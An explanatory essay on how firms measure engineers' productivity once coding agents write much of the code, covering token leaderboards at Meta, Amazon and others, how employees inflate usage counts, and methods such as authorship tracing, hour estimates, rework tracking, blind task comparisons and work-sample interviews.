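A firm that can't rely on managers to rate engineers consistently across teams may prefer a count, such as the number of merged changes, that doesn't depend on how generous each manager is. Such a count is a proxy measure, an easily collected number that stands in for the value the firm cares about. Firms have counted lines of code, commits, pull requests and closed tickets for years. Some now also track the tokens an engineer's AI tools use and the share of the engineer's code that AI writes.

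Proxy measures are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Coding agents make the target much easier to hit. They also change what the measures indicate, even when nobody is trying to cheat.

### Lines, commits, pull requests and tickets

Lines of code measure how much text an engineer added or changed in a program. When engineers typed the text themselves, the count was a rough guide to effort, but it never covered much of the job. *Amazon says developers spend ‘just one hour per day’ on actual coding* (Lake, 2024) reports that developers said they spent about an hour a day coding, so in an eight-hour day a line count would not measure the other seven hours of work.

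Line counts also stop reflecting effort when an agent writes the code. *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years* (Galetti, 2026) describes producing 100,000 lines with AI. Galetti, who began as a software developer but now runs human resources at Amazon, would probably outrank many full-time engineers on this measure. Counting lines also favours wordy solutions. For the pause button, an agent might write 1,200 lines, including its own date calculations, where an engineer who knew the billing system would reuse an existing function and need only 150. The agent's solution would score eight times as high, although the engineer's is easier to maintain.

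Commit counts measure how often an engineer saves a set of changes. Steady commits used to suggest progress in small, reversible steps, though some good engineers commit once a day and others every ten minutes. An AI agent can commit automatically after each step, so the count now partly reflects how the engineer has set up the agent. Engineers who spend the week on design or on a colleague's problem may have no commits.

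A merged pull request is better evidence, because somebody other than the author usually has to accept it. But agents now open pull requests too, and acceptance means less when overloaded reviewers approve more changes without comment, as they did at the company He and colleagues studied. Counting merged pull requests also penalises careful reviewers. If an engineer spends two days finding the fault in a colleague's pause button, the merged pull request counts only towards the colleague's total.

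Closed tickets are tasks marked as done in a tracker such as Jira. They are a closer match than code to what the firm wants, since someone at the firm asked for each task. Some teams weight tickets by story points, an estimate of each task's size. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes both story points and lines of code as simplified metrics that miss the nature of knowledge work. A task that a team estimated at five days before it had agents may now take an afternoon. An engineer can also collect points quickly by choosing clearly specified tasks and leaving vague ones to colleagues.

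Counting closed tickets can even reward bad work. If an engineer builds a pause button that fails for customers who pause on 31 January, someone opens a second ticket, and the same engineer can close that one too. An engineer who anticipated the problem gets credit for only one ticket.

### Tokens and the AI's share of the code

Token counts record how much text an engineer's AI tools read and write. In 2025, when many engineers had barely tried an agent, the count at least showed who was using one. It is much less useful for comparing engineers who all use agents. An agent that repeats failed attempts for an hour can use far more tokens than one that gets clear instructions and finishes in five minutes, and engineers can raise their counts by giving agents work nobody needs. People who write precise prompts look idle by comparison, as do people on leave and people whose work the current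 tools don't help with.

The share of an engineer's code that AI wrote used to show how far they had adopted the tools. Now that agents write most of the code at some firms, differences in this share may mainly show who still edits the code by hand. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 lines and an engineer replaces 200 faulty ones, which makes the AI's share 80%. A colleague who submits all 1,000 lines unread gets 100%. If the firm treats a higher share as better, it penalises the engineer for correcting the agent. The engineer can avoid the penalty by asking the agent to make each correction, even one that takes two seconds to type.

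### Meta's ratings, leaderboard and reversal

In late 2025, Meta's head of personnel, Janelle Gale, announced that the company would expect "AI-driven impact" from its staff in 2026, according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026). In practice, Meta judged staff by how much they used chatbots and agents, according to *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026).

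Angelo (2026) reports in *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* that under Meta's 2026 review system, about 20% of employees would be rated "Outstanding" and be eligible for twice the base bonus. The next 70% would get 115% of the base bonus, and about 3% would get no bonus. Missing the top group could therefore cost an employee 85% of a base bonus. Meta planned to rate employees twice a year.

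An employee then built "Claudeonomics", a leaderboard named after Anthropic's Claude. It tracked token use by more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average. Munis calculates that, at $5 per million tokens, that person's use could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million.

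Some heavy users may have been worth the expense. Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, said that the company's best engineer spent the equivalent of their salary on tokens but was "5x to 10x more productive". Even if that is right, one excellent engineer's heavy token use doesn't show that other heavy users are excellent engineers.

Engineers at Meta told Gergely that many colleagues were running an internal agent that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result. They said people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work, which was obvious from their prompts. One developer blamed some outages on carelessly generated code. Another engineer suspected that Meta wanted the extra usage as training data for its next coding model, but this fits poorly with Meta's account that an employee built the leaderboard independently.

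Claudeonomics was taken down in April, two days after The Information reported on it. A message on the site said the reason was that its data had been shared outside the company. Meta said the employee had decided to remove it without any request from management. Neither explanation concerned how well tokens measure work. Meta also kept a separate official dashboard of token use for software engineers.

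Token use kept climbing. In June, Meta warned about 6,000 employees in a memo that internal AI costs could reach billions of dollars, Cornelißen reports. Staff had used 73.7 trillion tokens in just over 30 days, and Meta planned to introduce budgets in 2027. Also in June, Bosworth, who had earlier said there should be "no limit" on such spending, wrote that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind".

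In early September, Meta told engineers that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". In new review guidance, it dropped the "usage of AI" criterion and the "AI Native" classification, and described desired results as ones that "can be supported by AI or other means".

Meta called this a clarification. Spokesperson Tracy Clayton told WIRED that the company had always assessed employees on their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in performance reviews. Some employees disagreed and described it as a small but welcome change, because it relieved them of pressure to use AI where it didn't help. Meta's statement is hard to reconcile with guidance that had contained the label until then, although managers may have ignored the label when deciding ratings. Meta also denies the claim in the dismissed employees' lawsuit that low AI use during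 medical or family leave counted against them.

Some of the pressure remains. Pearl (2026), in *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*, reports that around the same time Meta was encouraging employees to try Hatch, an internal agent that apparently uses more tokens than ordinary coding tools. Trying it is voluntary, but employees expect managers to keep noticing who can use AI tools, so an engineer who prompted all day to meet the old criterion would have little reason to stop.

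### Amazon's leaderboard and its October guidance

In May 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon employees were running the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to inflate their token counts. According to Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, Amazon had told employees that token use would not affect their reviews, but several worried that managers watched it anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. Such assurances may not relieve employees' worries while managers can still see their token use.

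The employees were competing on Kirorank, a leaderboard of activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI development platform. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amazon closed the leaderboard in May. The company said Kirorank had been a trial version and was never an approved tool. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

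Amazon still measures its developers' AI use. It aims for more than 80% of them to use AI every week, according to *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026). It also adopted "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code and ignores raw token totals. This is an improvement if Amazon can tell which code is useful.

*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) sets out new guidance that Amazon published for its engineers on 27 October. In the guidance, Amazon accepts that some work doesn't benefit from current AI tools and calls this "a finding, not a failing" if the engineer can explain why. It also calls token use, tool adoption and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" measures. Amazon would prefer to judge long-term outcomes, but these arrive late and are hard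 to separate from everything else that affects the business.

In the same guidance, Terkowitz defends the flawed measures, writing that they correlate well with the results that matter and should continue to for some time, partly because the teams that have embraced AI most are delivering more. The guidance therefore says engineers may use them "with care and judgement" when thinking about their careers and their organisation's performance. Tilo points out that it doesn't state whether Amazon uses the measures in formal reviews or promotions.

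The correlation may well be real, but it is a poor basis for judging individuals. Able teams may adopt new tools sooner and would have delivered more even without them. A real correlation would also leave many exceptions. Suppose token use and the value of an engineer's work have a correlation of 0.3 and both follow a bell curve. About 29% of the engineers in the lowest tenth by token use would still do more valuable work than the average engineer, and a firm that dismissed the whole tenth would lose them.

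Amazon's advice to managers is more sensible because it treats the count as a reason to ask questions. It tells them to look at the 10th percentile of AI users to find out why those people aren't benefiting, and at the 90th percentile to check whether heavy use is producing more finished work. The second check could identify an engineer who uses many tokens without getting more done, but it could miss one who only prompts if the manager judges finished work by counting merged changes.

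### How engineers inflate their usage

Microsoft has had a token leaderboard since January 2026, according to Gergely. Some of the company's most senior engineers were in the top five, although people at that level had generally written little code. Vice-presidents who spent most of the day in meetings were in the top 20. They may have been enthusiastically trying a new tool, or running long tasks in the background, so a high rank did not prove that someone was doing an engineer's job.

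Other Microsoft dashboards track AI usage and compare the percentages of code written by AI and by hand. One fairly new engineer, worried about job security, admitted to inflating these numbers. The engineer asks the AI questions that the documentation already answers, even though getting an answer this way takes ten times longer. They also have it build prototypes they intend to throw away, and give it tasks they could do much faster by hand, which it fails at. They do this to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI", not to top the leaderboard.

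Salesforce expected engineers to spend a minimum amount on AI coding tools, which at one point was $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. A program on their computers showed this minimum and their own spending. Engineers could also look up what any colleague had spent, and many aimed for slightly more than the average. If every engineer spent 10% more than the previous month's average, the average would triple within a year without anyone doing more useful work.

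These accounts come from a handful of engineers. A survey of 1,000 developers in five countries, sponsored by Adaptavist, a consultancy that sells services to software teams, gives some idea of how widespread the behaviour is. *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports that half of the respondents said they use AI mainly to show management that they are adopting it. To meet their organisation's expectations, 52% use it more often than necessary, and 47% said their employer judges them on how much they use AI rather than on the quality of their work. Another concern, shared by 37%, is that they could lose their job if they don't use it.

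Adaptavist published these results in October 2026 along with advice to measure outcomes instead of adoption, so they support a case it wanted to make. Developers may also misjudge what their managers care about. Some of the 41% of respondents who would remove AI agents from the workforce entirely may call AI use unnecessary when their managers would find it helpful. But developers' beliefs matter even if they are wrong, because someone who expects to lose their job over low AI usage has a reason to inflate their usage.

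### The case for counting usage

Engineers won't necessarily use a tool because their firm bought it. Kapani (2026), in *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?*, puts adoption of Claude Code at 78% but daily use at 50%. Daily use isn't the right goal for everyone, but a firm that pays for a tool reasonably wants to know whether its engineers have tried it properly.

The strongest argument for usage counts is that they push hesitant people to experiment. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. A hesitant engineer may also need several weeks of practice before an agent saves any time. Counting usage lets an employer reward that practice before there are results to measure.

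DORA, a Google research programme that has studied software teams for more than a decade, accepts much of this argument. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) reports that about 30% of developers in DORA's research trust AI's output only a little or not at all. A leaderboard can give these developers a fairly low-stakes reason to try the tools. It can also help a firm find heavy users with unusually effective methods, who can teach everyone else.

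Conaway still concludes that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Token counts are easy to inflate, and engineers who want high output may accept bad code without checking it. Some developers reportedly keep their best prompts to themselves so colleagues can't overtake them, which defeats the purpose of finding expert users. An analysis Conaway cites found that the teams with the largest token budgets often delivered only slightly more software for ten times the cost. DORA considers company-wide totals meaningless and individual scores harmful, and suggests measuring use by team, application or type of task.

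DORA's advice against rewarding token use goes against the commercial interest of its owner, Google, which sells AI models. But the article relies largely on other people's reports about leaderboards, and DORA hasn't compared firms that score individuals with similar firms that don't. The advice is probably right for firms where most engineers already use agents, but it is less convincing for a firm where half the engineers have never used one.

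Shopify shows how a firm can get some of the benefit of tracking AI usage. It celebrated its heaviest token users in 2025, when the tools were weaker and many developers needed a push to try them. It later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and it cuts off an agent if spending spikes. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, talks to the top spenders about what they are building, which would make pointless use embarrassing. Thawar told Gergely that engineers whose tokens were unusually expensive were doing interesting, in-depth work. The token count only helped him decide whom to talk to, and the useful information came from the conversations.

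Even Shopify hasn't completely solved the problem. In September 2026, its chief executive, Toby Lütke, complained about "slop grenades", which are AI-generated emails and code that give colleagues more to review.

### How a prompting-only engineer can come top

Encouraging people to try agents is a different goal from deciding whom the firm can do without. For the second goal, usage counts and code counts share a flaw that careful design can't easily remove: an engineer who only prompts can rank first on all six counts.

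In an invented month at the subscription company, one engineer checks the agent's work carefully and another just passes it on.

| | Careful engineer | Prompting-only engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 4,000 | 30,000 |
| Commits | 40 | 160 |
| Merged pull requests | 8 | 25 |
| Closed tickets | 8 | 30 |
| Tokens used | 60 million | 900 million |
| Share of code written by AI | 85% | 100% |
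| Colleagues' hours spent reviewing and repairing the work | 8 | 60 |
| Merged changes that a colleague with an agent couldn't have made | 5 | 0 |

The prompting-only engineer leads on the first six rows, which the company can fill in automatically. The last two rows come much closer to measuring marginal contribution, but the final one depends on what would have happened if a colleague had done the work, which no dashboard records. If the company dismissed the prompting-only engineer, someone else could take over the same tasks with the same agent, and might produce the same code and use just as many tokens.

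Checking and specifying work can also lower an engineer's counts, because it takes time that could go to prompting for more code. An hour spent asking the finance department about refunds produces no code. If the engineer learns that the feature isn't worth building, the company saves a lot of money, but the engineer submits one fewer pull request. Correcting the agent's code by hand reduces the AI's share of the code, and knowing which existing function to reuse reduces the number of lines.

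A score that combines the six counts would look more objective but could still rank the two engineers in the wrong order. Averaging helps much less when the errors are in the same direction, and a single agent running unattended can raise all six counts at once.

Low counts are no easier to interpret. The careful engineer in the table has low counts, but so does someone who does almost nothing or who spent half the month on sick leave. A manager could find out the reason by asking, but counting saves little time if the manager has to ask everyone with a low count.

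If the company dismissed the careful engineer for merging only eight changes, colleagues would also have good reason to stop asking the finance department about refunds, as Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts.

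## Methods that try to isolate an engineer's own contribution

Counts of code and tokens credit an engineer with everything the agent does. Firms and researchers have tried to separate the engineer's contribution from the agent's by recording who wrote each line, estimating how long the work would have taken a person, tracking the code after release, or giving the same tasks to someone else.

### Tracing which lines an agent wrote

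Git AI is an add-on to Git, the program that most software teams use to record changes to their code. It marks the lines an agent writes as AI-written and any changes the engineer makes between the agent's edits as human. When the engineer commits the work, Git AI attaches a note that links each AI-written line to the session that produced it. The notes survive most, but not all, ways of rearranging a project's history. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard for the same kind of record, adds categories for lines of mixed or unknown origin.

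A firm can use these notes to calculate how much of each engineer's code a person wrote. Notes made at the time should be fairly accurate, but working out authorship afterwards is very hard. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, removed the agents' signatures from a collection of 7.8 million commits and tested whether software could still identify the agents' work. About two thirds of the commits that the best detector attributed to agents were labelled as human. Most of the signal came from the length of the commit message and the size of the change, and much less from the code. Agents may in fact have helped with some of the commits labelled as human, because *AgenTag* (2026) found that at least 5% of the pull requests labelled as human in a research dataset disclosed an agent's help.

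Horikawa and colleagues describe an open-source project in which a maintainer rejected a change that added 8,770 lines, judging it probably AI-generated. The contributor said AI had only autocompleted code, and the project's records weren't enough to determine who was right. An employer that accused an engineer on similar evidence would have no better way to find out.

Engineers can easily manipulate the labels. Claude Code lets users replace its signature with any text, and Cursor lets them turn its signature off. Git AI doesn't depend on these signatures, but an engineer who pasted in code from a chatbot in a browser would presumably get credit for writing it.

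Even perfect records of authorship would not include an engineer's work specifying and checking the code, because the agent may write every line both for a careful engineer and for one who submits its first attempt unread. The Agent Trace standard explicitly excludes assessment of the AI code's quality.

The link to the session is more useful than the percentage, because a manager can see what the engineer asked for and corrected. Atlassian describes a product called DX in which the agent scores each session on whether the engineer set a clear goal with enough context, gave helpful feedback, and kept the task to a sensible size. These scores capture some of the work of specification. But an agent is much better at judging whether an instruction is clear than whether it is right, so a clear instruction to refund annual customers twice might score well. An engineer could also get a second AI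 to write an impressive brief. Atlassian recommends using the scores to improve documentation and prompting, and offers no evidence that engineers with high scores produce better software.

### Estimating how long a person would have taken

A firm can also value a piece of work by the hours a competent engineer would have needed to do it by hand. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) describes a system that does this for the company's agent, Devin. An AI model reads the record of a finished session, including the user's messages, everything Devin did and the resulting code. It discards sessions that produced nothing useful, such as those where the customer rejected every pull request. It then estimates how many hours an engineer with the right expertise would have needed, ignoring any detours Devin took.

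To validate the system, Cognition asked 126 users how long 258 of their sessions would have taken without Devin. It used 25 of those sessions to develop the method and the rest to test it. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.74 with the users' on a logarithmic scale, where mistaking one hour for two counts as much as mistaking ten for twenty. The model's estimates explained about 54% of the variation in the users' estimates. The number of lines changed explained 27% in the sessions that had line counts.

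About half of the estimates were within a factor of two of the user's figure. So if the model estimates eight hours for a task, there is a roughly even chance that the user would have said less than four or more than sixteen. Cognition considers single estimates noisy but totals reliable, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out over many sessions.

Errors in the model's estimates cancel less well for one engineer than for a whole company. Roughly half of the remaining disagreement between the model's estimates and users' own came from differences between users rather than between one user's sessions. If the model's estimates for an engineer are 40% too low on average, they will still be 40% too low after 500 sessions. Some users may have overestimated everything, in which case the model's estimates could be more accurate than theirs. Nobody timed the work by hand, so the data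 can't show which estimates were more accurate.

A bigger problem for judging engineers is that the score measures what Devin contributed. Cognition deliberately deducts whatever the user already worked out. Suppose adding the pause button would take 12 hours by hand, including four to work out the rules and plan the change. An engineer who pastes in the bare request leaves all 12 hours of work to Devin, while one who supplies a plan leaves only eight. The deduction is right for showing a customer what the agent is worth, but a manager who took the score as the engineer's productivity would rate the engineer who supplied no plan 50% higher.

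A firm could try to reverse the calculation by estimating the whole task, subtracting Devin's share and crediting the engineer with the remaining four hours. But if either estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two, a four-hour difference means very little. Engineers could also raise their scores by choosing work that looks slow to do by hand, whether or not anyone needs it. Cognition acknowledges that the system counts a merged change in full even if it later fails.

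### Scoring the code itself

Researchers at Stanford estimate hours from the code alone. In *Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews* (2024), ten experienced Java programmers rated 70 commits by 18 developers, estimating how long each commit would take them, how difficult the problem was and how easy the code would be to maintain, among other things. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict these ratings from features such as the code's structure, its complexity and the number of lines changed. Its predictions correlated at 0.86 with the experts' average for total hours, but at only 0.30 for maintainability, on which the experts agreed less.

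The test was easier than it sounds. The researchers trained the model on nine raters and tested it on the tenth, so the training data already included other experts' ratings of the same 70 commits. This is much weaker evidence that the model can score new code than a test on unseen commits would be. BlueOptima's *Review of "Predicting Expert Evaluations of Software Code Reviews"* adds that nobody compared the experts' estimates of hours with the actual time spent. The objection is sound, although BlueOptima sells a competing measure.

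One of the researchers, Yegor Denisov-Blanch, used this approach in late 2024 to argue that about 9.5% of software engineers "do virtually nothing". He called them ghost engineers and defined them as those who scored below a tenth of the median. The data covered more than 50,000 engineers, but according to 404 Media's *Are Overemployed 'Ghost Engineers' Making Six Figures to Do Nothing?*, he had published only a few graphs on Twitter.

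According to yieldcode.blog, about 58% of the ghost engineers made fewer than three commits a month, and the others made trivial changes such as deleting a line. A simple commit count would also have flagged most of the group. Jellyfish's *Are 10% of Devs Actually "Ghost Engineers"?* lists harmless reasons for few or trivial commits. An engineer may work on a project that the researchers can't see, or commit from a second account. Two people may program together and commit under one name. Senior engineers may spend their time designing systems and mentoring.

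Denisov-Blanch told 404 Media that his team excludes people whose employers say their jobs go beyond writing code. When the team asked companies about the people it had flagged, some said those people were fine and others were very surprised. The method therefore seems to flag both people who do very little and people who do useful work elsewhere, so a firm that dismissed everyone on the list could lose useful staff. Nobody can say how far off the 9.5% figure is without knowing how many of each it includes.

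The idea also works less well now that AI agents can write the code. An engineer can have an agent submit respectable code every morning and do no other work, and a model that estimates human hours from code would credit the engineer with all of it. The engineer could raise the score further by asking for a more elaborate design, since the estimate depends on classes, interfaces and complexity. The Stanford project has continued, and Stanford's *Software Engineering Productivity Research* says it has worked with more than 600 organisations.

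Language models could do the scoring instead, but their scores aren't fully consistent. The Stanford researchers had four models each assess the same 70 commits five times, with identical instructions and the setting that should produce the least variation, and the assessments still differed. Those models are now old, but a firm could easily repeat the test on a current one before using its scores in pay decisions.

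### Following changes after release

Estimates made when the code is new can't include faults that appear later, such as the one on 31 January. A firm can instead wait and record how much of an engineer's code has to be rewritten, which changes cause incidents or have to be reversed, and how long colleagues spend reviewing and repairing the work. Hilska (2026), in *Measuring the productivity impact of AI coding tools*, reports that some organisations now track rework over six months. Hilska's company, Swarmia, sells tools for measuring engineering teams.

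Counting colleagues' time against a change's author can reverse a ranking of engineers. In the invented month at the subscription company, the prompting-only engineer merged 25 changes and took up 60 hours of colleagues' time, while the careful engineer merged eight changes and took up eight hours. If colleagues' time is worth $150 an hour, it cost $9,000 for the prompting-only engineer and $1,200 for the careful one.

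| | Prompting-only engineer | Careful engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' time | $9,000 | $1,200 |
| Net value if each merged change is worth $400 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Net value if each merged change is worth $500 | $3,500 | $2,800 |

The careful engineer ranks higher if a typical change is worth $400 and lower if it is worth $500. The firm would have to know that value to within about a fifth to rank the two engineers correctly, and few firms do. It would also have to assume that the two engineers' changes are equally valuable, which is probably wrong.

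Rework is no easier to interpret. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 pull requests to see whether developers modified agents' code sooner than people's. They identified nine choices that researchers have to make in such a study, such as whether to count lines or whole pull requests, and ran 88 versions of the analysis.

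For agents that work under a developer's supervision, whether close or loose, the analysis choices mostly changed the size of the result, not its direction. For the autonomous agent Devin, the conclusion depended on those choices. When Rahman and colleagues compared code across projects and treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 versions of the analysis found that developers modified Devin's code sooner. When the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three did, which is no more than random labels would produce.

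The same problem arises with one engineer's record, which contains far less data. If the company redesigns its billing page and replaces 500 lines that an engineer wrote, a line count records 500 failures, though there may have been none. An engineer on a product that changes every month will have more rework than an equally good engineer on a product that nobody changes. Rahman and colleagues also found that simple keyword rules were poor at identifying why someone had changed the code, so a firm that searches for the word "fix" will often blame the wrong change. Labels from language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people's labels agreed with each other.

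Incidents matter more than rewritten lines, but they are too rare to use for comparing individuals. Suppose a careless engineer causes two serious incidents a year on average and a careful one causes one. If incidents occur at random, the careless engineer has about a 39% chance of causing no more incidents than the careful one in any given year.

Engineers can improve these scores by avoiding the old billing system, where faults are likely, or by hiding a repair inside the next new feature. Counting review time against engineers gives them a reason to press colleagues for quick approval, and penalizes anyone whose reviewer is slow and thorough. Still, downstream records are valuable when someone reads them case by case. If three incidents came from changes that the author couldn't explain, a manager has something specific to discuss.

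### Comparing people on the same tasks

None of these methods shows what would have happened if somebody else had done the work. The direct way to find out is to give the same tasks to the agent alone, the agent with this engineer, and the agent with another engineer.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, offer a way of analysing such data. They had 667 people answer questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. Their method comes from item response theory, which test designers use to compare people who have answered different questions. In its simplest form, it says:

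*Log-odds of a correct answer = person's ability − question's difficulty*

Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. The correlation between them was 0.34, rising to 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, whose solo ability was easier to measure. At either correlation, someone can be good alone and mediocre with AI, or the reverse, so a firm that tests engineers without their usual tools may rank them wrongly. People who did well with AI tended to write prompts that took account of what the model knew and could do, though the study can't show that this caused their better results.

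Most participants answered only three questions alone, which is too few to measure one person, and Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individuals. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from maintaining a billing system. The method also needs several people to attempt the same question, to distinguish a hard question from a weak candidate. Engineers seldom do the same task, since a bug fixed by one engineer doesn't need to be fixed by another.

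Some firms compare each engineer with their own past instead. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks. They estimate that engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks without it, for the same measured coding effort. Comparing people with themselves removes lasting differences between engineers, which helps to estimate the tool's average effect. But a firm choosing between engineers wants to measure those differences. Ranking people by how much they gain from the tool would also favour those who do badly without it.

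To compare engineers directly, a firm could pick 20 past tasks, give each engineer a separate copy of the code, and have someone mark the results without knowing who produced them.

| Who did the tasks | Finished correctly, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 9 |
| Agent with this engineer | 12 |
| Agent with a colleague | 14 |

This engineer adds three tasks to what the agent can do alone, and the colleague adds five. If the colleague had time to take over all of the work, the firm would apparently finish two more tasks without this engineer.

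However, both engineers succeeded on the same ten tasks and both failed on the same four. All the evidence about who is better comes from the other six, of which the colleague got four right and this engineer two. If the two were equally good, six such tasks would split at least that unevenly 69% of the time. The margin of error for the gap between their success rates is roughly:

*1.96 × √((share of tasks with different results − gap²) ÷ number of tasks)*

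With 20 tasks, this is 1.96 × √((0.30 − 0.01) ÷ 20), or about 24 percentage points. The table shows how it shrinks with more tasks if the proportions stay the same.

| Tasks | This engineer's success rate minus the colleague's | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −10 points | −34 to +14 |
| 100 | −10 points | −21 to +1 |
| 400 | −10 points | −15 to −5 |

Even 100 tasks wouldn't quite rule out that the two engineers are equally good. The firm would need about 230 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size. At half a day per task, each engineer would spend half a working year on problems the firm had already solved.

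Comparing a whole team makes it easier to pick the wrong person. Suppose ten engineers are equally good and each has a 65% chance of finishing any task, independently of the others. After 20 tasks, the lowest scorer will typically have finished about ten and the highest about 16. A firm that dismissed the lowest scorer would be acting on a gap that looks convincing but is due to chance.

A short comparison can still reveal a very large gap. If, out of 20 tasks, an engineer solved none that the agent had failed on its own, while colleagues solved eight, luck would be an unlikely explanation. The firm should run the agent alone more than once, because the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. It also has to keep the tasks secret, because an engineer could otherwise find the original solution in the project's history and submit it.

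### Work samples and interviews with an agent

A work-sample test gives every candidate the same realistic task. Employers can watch candidates work on it for an afternoon, whereas they can't follow a candidate's code for six months before hiring them. If the job involves agents, a sensible test allows them, since Riedl and Weidmann's results suggest that performance without AI is only a partial guide to performance with it.

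For example, the firm could give candidates a small billing program, an AI agent, and a request to let customers pause their subscriptions. Part of the score would depend on whether they notice that the request doesn't specify how to handle annual plans. Another part would depend on how they handle a live bug, such as the program never charging a customer again after a pause. The interviewer could then change a requirement and ask which parts of the code the change affects. An engineer who only passes on the agent's work should find this hard to answer, even if the program runs.

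The test should also include both bad output that candidates should reject and good output that they should accept. Suppose an interviewer shows six changes written by an agent, three of them faulty. Someone who approves all six or rejects all six gets three right. Someone who guesses each time has an 11% chance of getting at least five right. With 12 changes, a guesser has only a 2% chance of getting at least ten right, so a longer test is worth the extra time. The interviewer should also ask for reasons, because a candidate can reject a faulty change for a reason unrelated to the fault.

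Employers have long used work samples in hiring, but mostly before coding agents existed. A firm can check its own test by comparing new hires' scores with their job performance a year later. The comparison leaves out rejected applicants, some of whom might have done better, and a few dozen hires give only a rough estimate of how well the test predicts performance.

Candidates can cheat by finding the questions in advance or having a second AI suggest answers during the interview. In-person work and varied follow-up questions make both harder. A live test also favours people who talk well under pressure, a skill that may have little to do with checking code carefully. Allowing time to prepare a written explanation would help some candidates who struggle to talk under pressure, but the agent could write it for them.

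Testing existing staff on unfamiliar code puts them on equal terms, but it doesn't measure their knowledge of the firm's own systems, such as an old billing system, which may be what the firm would miss most. A test that uses the firm's own code measures more of that knowledge, though it favours whoever has worked on that part of the program. With either test, one poor result shouldn't outweigh several years of work that colleagues have seen.

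### Combining several kinds of evidence

Since each method misses something different, a firm can use several and have people weigh the results. Practitioners seem to like the idea of combining measures. *AI-Era Software Developer Productivity and Performance Metrics* (Luo and Guo, 2026), a paper for the information systems conference AMCIS, reports the results of an anonymous survey from February 2026. A large majority of respondents wanted firms to evaluate people on a portfolio of measures to reduce gaming. Respondents were only moderately confident that current measures reflect performance with AI, and said that firms rely widely on counts of volume. They strongly preferred measures of how effectively people use AI, how much time they save, how complex their tasks are, and how much verification and integration they do.

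The abstract doesn't give the number of respondents or the size of the majority, so the survey is weak evidence of what engineers in general want. The survey also doesn't test whether a portfolio identifies valuable engineers better than a single measure. Chen et al. (2026), who surveyed nearly 3,000 developers at the bank BNY Mellon, also argue for looking at several measures together.

DORA and SPACE, the best-known frameworks for measuring software work, also use several measures, and managers may want to rank engineers by them. DORA's measures include how often a team deploys its software and how many of its changes fail. Third Bit's *Defining Productivity* lists the belief that DORA's measures capture individual productivity as a misconception, because they describe what a team or organisation delivers. If a deployment fails, the failure rate doesn't show whose mistake it was.

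DORA warns that teams are likely to game its measures if managers turn them into goals, for instance by requiring every application to be deployed several times a day. It also considers combining figures from teams in different circumstances problematic. According to TechTarget, one of DORA's annual reports warned against using the measures improperly to compare teams. Comparing individuals is harder still, because it also requires working out who did what within the team.

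*Developer Productivity with GenAI* (2025) explains that SPACE divides productivity into five dimensions: how satisfied and healthy engineers are, how well their work turns out, how much they do (activity), how well they work together, and how far they can get without delays or interruptions. Activity, which includes commits and code reviews, is the easiest to count, so a ranking would probably rely on it most. Some of the other dimensions make little sense as a personal score. An engineer who feels miserable may be doing excellent work on a badly run team, and collaboration depends on more than one person. SPACE also doesn't specify how to weight the dimensions, so a manager who wanted to rank everyone would have to decide, for example, how many commits make up for one unanswered question from a colleague.

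Colleagues and managers can judge an engineer's own contribution, though imperfectly, if the firm gives their judgement some structure. Several of them could each answer the same written questions before discussing them. Which decisions did this engineer make that the agent would probably have got wrong? Which faults did they catch, and which did others have to repair? Who could take over their work, and how long would that take? Each answer should cite specific work that someone else can look up, and a manager from another team should read the answers for everyone being compared.

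These answers and the records from the other methods can be used to check each other. If reviewers say that an engineer's changes are hard to understand, the firm can see whether reviews of them take longer. If an engineer has a high rework rate, a colleague may know that the company changed its mind about the feature twice. A second independent rater also helps. With the correlation of 0.52 between supervisors that earlier research found, averaging two of them would raise reliability to about 0.68, which still leaves a lot of room for error.

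Ordinary holidays also provide some evidence at no extra cost, since the firm can see which problems nobody else can fix while an engineer is away. But a firm that rewards engineers whose absence causes problems will end up with worse documentation.

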